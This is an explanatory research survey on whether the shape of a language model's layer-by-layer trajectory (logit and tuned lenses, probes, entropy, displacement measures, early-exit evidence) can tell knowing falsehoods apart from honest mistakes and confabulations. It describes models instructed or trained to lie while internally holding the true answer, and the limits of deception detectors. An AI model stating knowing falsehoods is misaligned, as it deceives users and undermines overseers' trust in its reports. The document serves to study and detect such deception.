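# Reading honesty from the shape of layer-by-layer trajectories in language models

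## What is a layer-by-layer trajectory, and why might its shape bear on honesty?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. To produce each piece, it passes a long list of numbers through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and a researcher with access to the model's internals can take a measurement after every layer. The measurements for one input, ordered from the first layer to the last, form a curve called the layer-by-layer trajectory, or depth trajectory. Researchers who study these curves hope that false statements produce different shapes depending on why the model made them. The model may have learned a wrong fact in training, it may have had no relevant information, or it may state a falsehood even though it gives the true answer whenever someone asks directly.

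Much of the interest in these trajectories comes from lie detection. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that reliably predicting when an AI system is deceiving people, without necessarily needing behavioural evidence, would help reduce the risks of advanced systems. The wording of a false answer often doesn't show why the model gave it, so researchers look for evidence in the computation that produced it.

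### From tokens to a curve

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is usually thousands of entries long. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the rest of the computation as a series of additions to this vector. Every layer contains two blocks. The attention block gathers information from the current and earlier token positions and adds it to the vector at the current one. The feed-forward block then works on that position alone and adds its own result. The vector that collects all these additions is the residual stream, and its value after a particular layer is the hidden state at that layer. In symbols,

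hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ)

where hₗ is the hidden state after l layers and fₗ(hₗ) is what the next layer adds, also called the displacement. (The notation hides one thing: through attention, the addition also depends on hidden states at earlier positions.) *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) gives the geometric picture that goes with this formula. The successive hidden states are points on a path, and each layer moves the point a step further.

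After the last layer, the output head turns the final hidden state into a prediction. It rescales the vector, multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A path through thousands of dimensions is hard to plot or compare with another, so researchers usually apply a readout, a rule that turns each hidden state into a single number or a probability distribution. For example, a readout can give the probability a certain answer would get if the output head were applied to the hidden state at a middle layer. Plotting such a number across layers gives a curve, whose endpoint is the value after the last layer. Because models differ in their number of layers, expressing depth as a fraction makes their curves easier to compare,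 with 0 for the input to the first layer and 1 for the output of the last.

There is some reason to expect the middle of such a curve to carry information that the endpoint lacks. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained readouts for every layer of eight open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They distinguish three phases. In roughly the first fifth of the layers, candidates for the next token already appear, superimposed on one another. The next three fifths narrow down the candidates, and the last fifth converts the selected token into the form that the output head needs. The token finally selected was already the top candidate at about 20% of positions when the first phase began and at 35% when it ended. These figures are averages over ordinary text, so they describe prediction in general, not truth.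 Still, if the middle layers rule out candidates, a true answer could be among those ruled out, and the endpoint might show little trace of it.

### Linear probes and AUROC

Much of the work on honesty uses a readout called a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced as a tool for studying the layers inside a network. The researcher collects hidden states at one layer for many examples with known labels, such as true and false statements, and fits a linear classifier to them. For a hidden state h the probe computes

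p = σ(w · h + b)

where the fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the offset b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. In effect the probe measures how far h lies along one direction in space.

Alain and Bengio found that the classes became steadily easier to separate at deeper layers. Their curve measures how well the examples in a whole dataset separate at each layer, whereas a depth trajectory follows a single example through the layers. The dataset's curve can rise smoothly even when the trajectories of individual examples jump at different layers.

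A successful probe shows that the information can be recovered from the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

The usual score for a detector is the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (a curve of error rates, unrelated to depth). The AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a lie detector scores three lies at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest answers at 0.6 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC does not depend on any alarm threshold, which makes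 studies easier to compare, but a detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise more false alarms than a user would tolerate.

### Four ways to get a capital wrong

*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "What is the capital of Australia?" If a model answers "Sydney" instead of the correct "Canberra", it could have reached that answer in at least four different ways.

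- Honest mistake: the model's stored associations support the false answer. Its training text tied Sydney to Australia so strongly that "Sydney" is simply what it has learned.
- Confabulation: the model has no stored knowledge that bears on the question. The sentence calls for a city, and the model supplies one.
- Knowing falsehood: the model reliably answers "Canberra" when asked plainly, but now the prompt tells it to lie, or puts it in a role where the truth is costly.
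- Failed recall: the model answers "Canberra" to one wording and "Sydney" to another, although nothing in the prompt asks for a falsehood or rewards one.

Studies of real models give clearer examples. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", an honest mistake, since the city's name often appears near Obama's. For Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has no relevant knowledge, it may answer "Portland", which is a confabulation. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) includes an odd case of failed recall. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then switched to the Arctic fox under a prompt that asked for entirely factual answers. Failed recall does not always come with hesitation.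 *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes models that err with high certainty on questions whose answers they know.

"Knowing" describes behaviour here and does not imply awareness or require intent. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) count a statement as a lie only if it contradicts the model's belief and aims to make someone accept it as true. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) drop the second condition in *Did you lie?*, and our definition of a knowing falsehood is closer to theirs.

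Terminology varies a good deal between papers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses "confabulation" for any confident error that persists however the question is reworded, which includes both the honest mistakes and the confabulations described above. Its "semantic illusion" is close to failed recall.

### How researchers assign the labels

The most common way to test whether a model knows an answer is to ask the same question several times. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, sample ten answers to each question and call it known if at least eight are right, unknown if at least eight are wrong. Simhi and colleagues sample six answers and keep only the questions where all six are right or none is. They then put the known questions into altered prompts. Models answered 4% to 24% of them wrong, but the top of that range comes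 from prompts that already contained false answers. When the alteration was only a request for factual precision, the rate was 4% to 12%, which is a fairer estimate of how often models fail to recall an answer they know.

Kim and colleagues reword the question instead, and also vary the instructions and the sampling settings. They count an error as recoverable if any variant produces the right answer. About ten paraphrases gave stable labels, and 62% of errors were recoverable, while 36% were not. This test is lenient, though. The median recoverable question was answered correctly under only 17% of paraphrases for one model and 13% for the other, and some of those successes may be luck. Many such questions might well count as unknown under Yang and colleagues' ten-sample rule. An untried paraphrase might also have recovered some of the errors labeled unrecoverable, so Kim and colleagues treat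 their rate of unrecoverable errors as an upper bound.

Accuracy cannot separate an honest mistake from a confabulation, because both count as wrong. To distinguish them, Cheang and colleagues block attention from the tokens that name the subject ("Barack Obama") and measure how much the model's output distribution shifts. If it shifts by more than the average for correct answers, the error depended on associations with the subject. They call such errors associated hallucinations, their closest category to honest mistakes. Of 8,787 errors by LLaMA-3-8B, 1,406 (16%) met this threshold. The threshold is strict, since some correct answers must also fall below it, so some honest mistakes probably ended up in the other group. Either group can also include failed recalls, because the procedure does not reword the question.

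To label an answer a knowing falsehood, researchers need evidence of what the model answers without pressure and a false answer under pressure. Ren and colleagues ask about each proposition three times in neutral terms, add two indirect questions if the answer is binary, and exclude cases with inconsistent replies. They then compare the neutral answer with the one given under a prompt that encourages lying. They use a language model to extract the answers, and the resulting verdicts matched those from hand labels in 86.4% of 150 test cases, so even this careful procedure mislabels perhaps one case in seven. Cooney and colleagues, at the AI Security Institute, likewise keep only trivia questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt.

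Smith and colleagues object that a prompt meant to induce a lie may instead change what the model treats as true, or the model may take it as an invitation to play a part. Training a model to state falsehoods has a similar problem. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise, and it might have come to believe the claim or have learned a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models trained to behave deceptively and found limited evidence that most held beliefs contrary to what they said. If the prompt or the training has replaced the true answer, the model may have nothing to suppress, so a curve without any sign of suppression would not count against the idea that real lies show such a sign.

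### The hypothesis

Two findings make it plausible that lies, honest mistakes and confabulations produce trajectories with different shapes. Yang and colleagues report that a model instructed to lie first represents the true answer and then transforms it, while hallucinated answers lack such a stable representation. Cheang and colleagues report that errors driven by association involve much the same internal process as correct recall. Together, these findings suggest that in a knowing falsehood, the true answer should form first and later layers should override it. In an honest mistake, the false answer should form steadily, much as a correct one would. In a confabulation, little should change until the late layers, when the model has to produce an answer.

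There is no agreement on how failed recall fits this scheme. The true answer might form and then give way to another answer, or the wording of the prompt might never trigger it. In the first case, a mistake and a lie would produce similar curves, so the shape alone would not show whether anything had pushed the model towards the falsehood.

An invented example illustrates the predictions. It uses the log-odds of the true answer over the stated one, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the true answer's probability to the stated answer's. At 0 the two answers are equally probable. At 2 the true answer is about seven times as probable as the stated one, and at −3 the stated answer is about twenty times as probable as the true one.

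| Invented curve | Depth 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing falsehood | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −3 | 0.4 |
| Honest mistake | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | −2.5 | −3 | −3 | −1.9 |
| Confabulation | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −3 | −0.6 |

All three curves end at −3, but they differ in the area between the curve and the zero line, counting stretches below zero as negative. The trapezoid rule estimates this area by joining neighbouring points with straight lines and adding up the resulting strips. Here that means halving the first and last values, adding the four in between, and multiplying the total by the spacing of 0.2. For the knowing falsehood this gives 0.2 × (0 + 0.5 + 2 + 2 − 1 − 1.5) = 0.4. These values illustrate what the hypothesis predicts and are not measurements from real models.

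In this example, a single reading at depth 0.6 gives 2, −2.5 and −0.5, which separates the three cases as well as the area does. The invented curves therefore support looking inside the model, but they don't show that the full shape is better than one well-chosen layer. The calculation also requires the true answer. Anyone who knows that answer can already tell that the statement is false, and can learn from the curve only what kind of falsehood it is. A detector for open questions would need a different quantity that researchers can compute at every layer without knowing the truth beforehand.

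## What can be measured at every layer, and what distorts the curve?

In a real model, training fits the output head only to the last hidden state, so reading an answer's probability from an earlier state requires assumptions that can change the shape of the curve. The invented log-odds curves were drawn as if this probability were as easy to read at depth 0.4 as at the end.

### Predictions from the middle layers

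The simplest readout applies the output head early. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method, the logit lens, in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. In symbols,

pₗ = softmax(W · norm(hₗ))

where norm is the model's final rescaling step, W is its output matrix, and softmax turns the resulting scores (logits) into probabilities. The final hidden state is hₗ plus everything the remaining layers add, so the logit lens computes what the model would predict if those layers added nothing.

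As nostalgebraist notes, a network could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, and applying the output matrix to the middle layers would then produce gibberish. But each layer only adds to the residual stream, and training usually favours small weights, so models tend somewhat to keep the same coordinates throughout. In GPT-2, the predictions often came close to the final ones well before the last layer, although very early layers sometimes gave nonsense such as "Garland".

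The logit lens fails on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that for BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. The lens was also biased on GPT-Neo-2.7B. When its predictions were averaged over many texts, those at most layers differed from the final ones by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits. Such a bias can by itself give a curve its shape. For example, if the lens assigns too little probability to "Canberra" in the middle layers, the curve for "Canberra" will climb towards the end even when nothing relevant has changed.

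Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a remedy. It corrects the hidden state before applying the output head:

pₗ = softmax(W · norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

Each layer has its own matrix Aₗ and offset bₗ, fitted on ordinary text to bring the prediction as close as possible to the model's final distribution. The fitting needs no labels for true and false, and it greatly reduced the bias.

The training target causes a different problem. A tuned lens learns which outputs usually follow a given middle state, so it can show an answer that is merely predictable at that point. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens tends to skip unspoken intermediate steps and show the final answer instead. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* also credits them with finding that the tuned lens does this more than the logit lens. If the middle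 layers of a lying model already make "Sydney" predictable, a tuned lens might show "Sydney" while "Canberra" is still present in the hidden state, and the bump that the hypothesis predicts would disappear.

The early part of a tuned-lens curve is also hard to interpret. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) examined the top guess after each layer of Pythia-6.9B. The ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia made up more than 75% of guesses after the first layer but only 33% of final predictions, and almost 80% of those early guesses later changed. Gupta and colleagues attribute the guesses to the model and ran ablations to check this. But a lens trained to match the final distribution would predict common tokens whenever the hidden state held little information, whether or not the model was guessing.

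*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, introduces an alternative called the Jacobian lens. It replaces Aₗ with a matrix that records how a small change in the hidden state at layer l affects the final hidden states at the current and later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts. If that matrix is the identity, the result is the logit lens. The Jacobian lens measures effects rather than correlations, but its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the model. It also includes effects on later positions, so a high score for "Canberra" does not necessarily mean that "Canberra" is the next word.

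The same computation can look like a late jump or an early commitment, depending on the lens. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, asked Llama-2-7B-chat about the mathematician Isaac Barrow's field. With one wording, the model answered correctly. With another, it failed to recall the answer and replied "not clear from the provided biographical information". Under the logit lens, the first token of the wrong reply did not gain probability until almost the last layer. Under the tuned lens, it was present from the first layer on.

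A rise in any of these curves means that the hidden state has moved towards a pattern the lens maps to the token. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that, with the logit lens, later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highly, and information the model uses may never reach the top of the ranking. So a low curve for the true answer is weak evidence that the model lacks that answer.

### Entropy

Entropy reduces a lens's whole distribution to one number, which measures how widely the probability is spread:

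Hₗ = −Σ pₗ(v) ln pₗ(v)

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and ln k when k tokens share it equally. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the entropy is at most about 10.4.

Ali, Caso and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Lens*, interpret a rise in entropy as the model adding candidate tokens and a fall as the model removing them. To check this, they counted how many tokens it takes to cover 60% of the probability at each layer. Changes in this count tracked changes in entropy fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88 in four models.

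Entropy doesn't show which tokens are likely. Suppose "Canberra" has probability 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.2 at one layer, and a few layers later the probabilities are reversed. The entropy is 0.50 at both layers. If the change is gradual, entropy rises to 0.69 when the two are equally likely, but an honest answer with two close candidates could produce the same peak.

The normal shape also depends on the model. Ali and colleagues found that entropy starts high and gradually falls in GPT models, while in Llama models it starts low, rises to a long plateau and falls only at the end. Llama's low start may not mean the model is certain early on, since the logit lens is least reliable in the early layers. Within a family, curves from models of different sizes line up well when depth is measured as a fraction of the total number of layers.

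Researchers can also compute entropy for separate parts of a layer. In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) apply the logit lens to the attention block's output, the feed-forward block's output and the residual stream, which gives three curves per input. They point out that the first two reflect what a single block adds to the residual stream, not what the whole model predicts.

### Probes and directions

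A probe can target truth more directly than a lens can. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses a common form, fitted afresh at each layer:

zₗ = wₗ · (hₗ − μₗ)/sₗ + bₗ

Here μₗ and sₗ are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate at that layer, and zₗ is the estimated log-odds of the label. Standardising the coordinates helps because, as *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports, their variances can differ substantially between layers, which makes comparisons of probes less reliable.

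Standardising a probe's inputs does not guarantee that its scores are comparable across layers. Suppose true and false statements form two bell-shaped groups of equal size and spread, with means d standard deviations apart along the probe's direction. A statement at the mean of the true group then gets log-odds of d²/2. If d is 1 at layer 10 and 2 at layer 20, its score rises from 0.5 to 2 because the groups are easier to separate, even though its position within its group hasn't changed.

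Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, argue that the comparison is valid because all the scores are log-odds. They average the scores over depth, and found that rescaling them first, or averaging probabilities instead, improved AUROC by at most 0.0018 in 18 combinations of model and dataset. This is good evidence that the average is robust, but much weaker evidence about the curve's shape, because stretching the scores at a few layers can move a peak while barely changing the average. Their method also picks the most informative attention head at each layer, so neighbouring points on the curve come from different components.

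Calibration solves part of the problem. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a second model, on separate data, that converts raw probe scores into probabilities. If a researcher does this at every layer, about 70% of the statements assigned a probability of 0.7 should be true, whichever layer the probe reads. But the probes at layers 5 and 25 could still be detecting different properties that both correlate with truth.

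The factuality direction is a simpler alternative. Yang and colleagues, in *Representations in Motion*, subtract the mean hidden state of false statements from that of true ones, at a single token position. Calling the difference gₗ and the midpoint between the two means mₗ, the score of a new example is

qₗ = gₗ · (hₗ − mₗ)/‖gₗ‖

where ‖gₗ‖ is the length of gₗ. A positive score puts the example on the true side. A researcher must decide whether to use one layer's direction throughout or compute a new one at each layer. A fixed direction keeps the yardstick constant, but its curve can fall to zero simply because the model now represents truth along another direction, and under instructions to lie the direction does rotate. A new direction at each layer avoids this but makes neighbouring values harder to compare.

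Hidden states also get longer across layers, which distorts projections. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that this length, or norm, tends to grow whenever a layer's addition points partly the same way as the existing vector. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that it grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. In Qwen3-8B-Base, a vector that kept the same angle to a fixed direction would therefore have a projection 4.4 times as large at the end. The lenses avoid this because they rescale the vector first.

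A researcher can divide projections by the norm or standardise them within each layer, which should discard little information. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that norms vary little between inputs at the same layer, so inputs differ mostly in direction.

None of these corrections helps if the direction measures something other than honesty. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) tested a direction based on the contrast between claiming and denying knowledge. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on one benchmark, but it was detecting denials rather than lies. It flagged 88% of lies, 95% of honest denials and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge. When the lies and honest denials had identical wording, it did no better than the best of a set of random directions. A curve from such a direction would follow the phrasing of the answer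 at every layer.

### How far each layer moves the hidden state

The readouts so far measure what a hidden state contains. Other measures describe the hidden state's path through the layers, treating the layer number as time. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) defines several of them from the displacement dₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ. The table applies them to an invented two-dimensional path through (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 4) and (3, 10).

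| Measure | Definition | Values on the invented path |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | vₗ = ‖dₗ‖, the length of the displacement | 3, 4, 6 |
| Acceleration | vₗ − vₗ₋₁ | 1, 2 |
| Jerk | change in acceleration | 1 |
| Directional curvature | cosine of the angle between dₗ and dₗ₋₁ | 0, 1 |
| Turning angle | the angle itself | 90°, 0° |
| Arc length | sum of all velocities | 13 |

The name "directional curvature" is confusing because Damirchi and colleagues describe higher values as more abrupt turns, but their formula gives 1 for a straight path and −1 for a complete reversal. They also define a kinematic curvature, the length of the change in displacement divided by the squared velocity. On the last step of the invented path, this gives 2/36, or about 0.06, even though the path is straight there, because speeding up also increases the value.

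High velocity means that a layer changed the hidden state a lot, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the prediction changed. If the last layer adds an exact copy of the hidden state to itself, the velocity equals the length of the original vector, but the final rescaling removes the change and the prediction stays the same. Conversely, a small displacement can change which of two close candidates ranks higher. Since velocity has no direction, a step towards "Canberra" can have the same value as one towards "Sydney".

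In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) claims more broadly that most of each layer's update only re-expresses the same content. Yoo approximated each update with a map that treats every token separately, and the approximation pointed in almost the same direction as the full update. Where the approximation was poor, substituting it for the real update changed the model's output more.

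These results do not establish that the larger part is only re-expression. A closer approximation should disturb the output less regardless of what the update does. Working on one token at a time is not evidence of re-expression either, because a feed-forward block that retrieves a fact also works this way.

Velocity also has a typical pattern across layers. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) ran ordinary Wikipedia text through Llama 3.1 8B and found the steepest acceleration in the last third of the model. A late burst of movement therefore suggests a lie only if it is larger than in comparable honest answers. A few unusual coordinates can also dominate the measure. Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 of Pythia 12B introduces two dimensions with extremely high variance, which could produce a spike in velocity there unrelated to the answer.

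### Which token supplies the curve?

Every token position has its own path through the layers, so a text of 20 tokens gives 20 curves. Jiang and colleagues read the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. Ali and colleagues join or average the curves of many generated tokens. Damirchi and colleagues keep every token and every layer in one sequence. In their tests of the displacement measures, using only the last token or averaging over tokens gave worse results.

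Averaging can create shapes that no single token has. If one token's curve jumps from 0 to 1 at depth 0.4 and another's jumps at 0.8, their average has two half-sized steps. With many such tokens, the steps blur into a ramp. Gupta and colleagues found this kind of difference in timing in answers of several tokens, such as "New York City", where the first token emerges much deeper in the model than the rest.

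A lens that reads only the first token of an answer cannot tell "New York" from "New Delhi" if both begin with the same token.

### Curves for analysis and curves for monitoring

Some readouts require knowing the correct answer to the case being studied, so they are useful for explaining known errors but not for monitoring. Examples include the invented log-odds curves and the probability or rank of the true answer. Jiang and colleagues plot the correct token's curve for a wording of the question that the model answers incorrectly, which shows whether the correct answer emerged at some layer and then faded.

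Other readouts can be computed from the model alone. These include entropy, the displacement measures, and the curve of the token the model outputs. *LLM Microscope* (2025) tracks that token's rank at each layer. A monitor could also compare the token with its strongest competitor at each layer. This would reveal a competing token that the model did not output, but not whether that token would have given a true answer.

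Probes and factuality directions need labelled examples for fitting, but using them afterwards doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Guo and colleagues read theirs at the last token of the prompt, before the model begins its answer. Such a monitor depends on its training examples resembling the cases it is later used on, and lies a model was told to tell about capital cities may not resemble the lies that matter.

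### Is the curve really a curve?

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, which give 33 hidden states (counting the input), 32 displacements, 31 accelerations and 30 values of jerk. Fernando and Guitchounds double the resolution by also measuring between the attention and feed-forward parts of each block, but measurements of whole blocks can't be finer than one per layer. Each layer has its own weights, so the value at layer 17 need not lie between those at layers 16 and 18.

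Some evidence still points to continuity. Fernando and Guitchounts found that individual coordinates correlate above 0.8 between successive measurements, even in the earliest layers. When they plotted each coordinate against its rate of change, it traced about 11 rotations on average over the depth of the model, and almost none after they shuffled the layers. Belrose and colleagues found that a tuned lens fitted to one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a modest loss.

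They also found abrupt changes, such as the new dimensions at layer 4 and often a sharp shift at the final layer. A gradual change in the hidden state can also produce a jump in the readout. When the log-odds between two answers move from −1 to 1, the probability of the first rises from 0.27 to 0.73. Before smoothing such curves, a researcher can hide the value at one layer, predict it from its neighbours, and check whether the prediction is more accurate than one made after shuffling the layers.

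## When does a model settle on its answer?

Engineers have studied this question to save computation. If a 32-layer model's prediction at layer 12 is already the one the last layer will give, stopping there would save more than half the computation without changing the choice of token. This technique, known as early exit, requires a test for whether the prediction has settled, and work on such tests has produced much of the evidence on when answers form.

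### Early exit, step by step

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, describe a system that generates each token as follows:

1. After each layer, the output head turns the hidden state into a distribution over tokens.
2. A confidence measure gives the layer a score from 0 to 1. The measure that allowed the earliest exits overall was the gap between the two highest probabilities.
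3. If the score reaches a threshold, the system outputs the top token and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise it computes the next layer and repeats the test.
4. Later tokens need this position's hidden state at every layer, so the system copies the last one it computed into the skipped layers.

Schuster and colleagues set the threshold by starting with a strict value and lowering it in steps. At each step, they compare outputs from the shortened computation with the full model's outputs on sample prompts. They stop when a statistical test no longer shows that the average difference is within a chosen tolerance.

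Schuster and colleagues tested the system on a T5 model with eight decoder layers. When summarising news articles, an oracle that exited at the first layer whose top token matched the final layer's needed only 1.53 layers per token, with almost no loss of quality. The actual system, which has no access to the final token when deciding whether to exit, used 5.73 layers under a strict tolerance and 2.62 under a looser one. However, the researchers had trained the model to predict the next token from every layer, so these figures are weak evidence about models without such training.

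### When ordinary models settle

"Settling" can refer to the first layer at which the final answer takes the lead (the first crossing) or to the layer from which it keeps the lead (the final crossing). Suppose the top tokens after each of five layers are "Sydney", "Canberra", "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Sydney". The first crossing for "Sydney" is at layer 1 and the final crossing is at layer 4. Reporting only the first crossing would hide the two layers at which "Canberra" led.

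Gupta and colleagues measured both crossings with the tuned lens. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. Correct one-token facts did so at about layer 15 in Pythia and 20 in Llama 3. For three-token facts in Pythia, the first token became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The final crossings showed a similar pattern.

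Wrong answers differed from right ones in that longer answers did not take more layers to begin than one-token answers. Gupta and colleagues suggest that recalling a wrong fact takes less effort. But the right and wrong answers came from different questions, which could also explain the difference.

Other work suggests that newer models settle very late. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) used an oracle that compared each layer's logits with the final ones and exited once they were similar enough, allowing accuracy to fall by up to five percentage points. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7% of its layers, but Llama 3 8B could skip only 0.18% and Qwen3 8B only 0.10%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was an exception at 7.3%. Further training also seemed to delay settling, since the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B came to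 resemble its final output later than the base version did.

Part of this lateness probably comes from the readout. Wei and colleagues applied the output head directly to the middle layers, which can contain a usable prediction well before the output head can decode it. In Kaplan's *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026), a direct readout halfway through Qwen2.5-0.5B produced an acceptable token at most 1.4% of the time, while a trained correction produced one 61% to 78% of the time. A token counted as acceptable if it was among the full model's most probable tokens, which together held 90% of the probability. *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) also recovers more accurate predictions than a direct readout, by running the remaining layers on just the start token and the last token of the prompt.

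How early a model settles also depends on the kind of text. Kaplan set a separate confidence threshold for each kind so that 90% of the tokens produced early would be acceptable. With these thresholds, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce 96% of its tokens at half depth when solving arithmetic word problems, 22% when explaining everyday topics in English, and 8% when explaining the same topics in Chinese. A study that compares lies with honest answers therefore has to match them for language and format, or it may measure those differences instead.

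Even on arithmetic, the most important tokens were not safe to produce early. Three models each solved all 60 test problems when run in full, but only 10, 12 and 28 with early exits at a confidence threshold of 0.7. The model that solved 12 still had an acceptance rate of 87%, the highest for any kind of text. Kaplan explains that a response had roughly 200 tokens, of which perhaps five carried the answer, so errors in those tokens barely affected averages over all tokens. An early mistake also becomes part of the context for later tokens, so these scores don't show how often the answer itself was still unsettled at half depth.

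Kaplan also tested whether a hidden state that has stopped changing indicates a settled prediction. The similarity between adjacent layers barely correlated with whether the early token was acceptable (rank correlations between −0.12 and 0.11), so a flat stretch in a velocity curve is poor evidence that the model has settled on its answer.

### "Overthinking the Truth"

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that a correct prediction can appear midway through the layers and then disappear. The researchers gave models classification tasks with up to 40 labelled examples in the prompt. In one toy task, a correct prompt labels onions as a vegetable and hockey as a sport. A false prompt shifts the labels consistently, for example by labelling every vegetable as a sport. The model then has to classify a new item. The main experiments covered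 eleven models and fourteen datasets, including film reviews, hate speech and news topics.

With 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower when the examples had false labels than when they had correct ones. The model increasingly chose the label that the false examples implied.

Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to measure accuracy after every layer. Accuracy under the two kinds of prompt was similar in the early layers and then diverged sharply. It tended to keep rising under correct labels and to fall under false ones. They located the split at the layer where the gap first reached half its final size. This was between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on all but two datasets, at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B, and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama 2 7B. They call the later decline overthinking, since stopping the model early would have given better answers.

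To find the cause, they removed different parts of the late layers. The table gives average percentage accuracy under false labels, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Full model | No late layers | No late attention | No late feed-forward blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

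GPT-J shows a large effect, almost all of it due to attention. The effect is smaller in GPT2-XL and within the noise in GPT-NeoX. It was more consistent elsewhere, where stopping Llama 2 7B at layer 19 beat running the full model on all fourteen datasets.

An attention block has several heads that work in parallel. Halawi and colleagues looked for what they call false induction heads, which attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item and so could copy the false label. Using only the toy task, they picked the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, and set their outputs to zero. Across the fourteen datasets, this closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap on average and lowered accuracy under correct labels by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely helped. In the toy task, the selected heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than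 the correct label's, while random sets of heads produced no such difference.

This is good causal evidence that copying contributes to the decline, although most of the gap remained. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some components or that setting a head to zero disturbs the model in other ways.

To check whether the model had merely learned new meanings for the labels, the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in a film-review task. The middle layers had done better than chance with the original words but did not with the letters, so their accuracy depended on the ordinary meaning of the labels.

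These accuracy curves describe whole datasets, but when GPT-J's accuracy falls from 47.7% midway to 37.4% at the end, at least 10% of individual inputs must have changed from right to wrong. A plot of one such input's log-odds might still show no crossing, because Halawi and colleagues adjusted for each model's bias towards particular labels. In a two-class task, they counted a prediction as right if the correct label's probability was above that label's median across the dataset, even if the other label was more probable. The decline also appeared on most datasets without this adjustment. It varied with the prompt's wording. In the film-review task, accuracy under false labels rose and then fell for ten of fifteen prompt formats.

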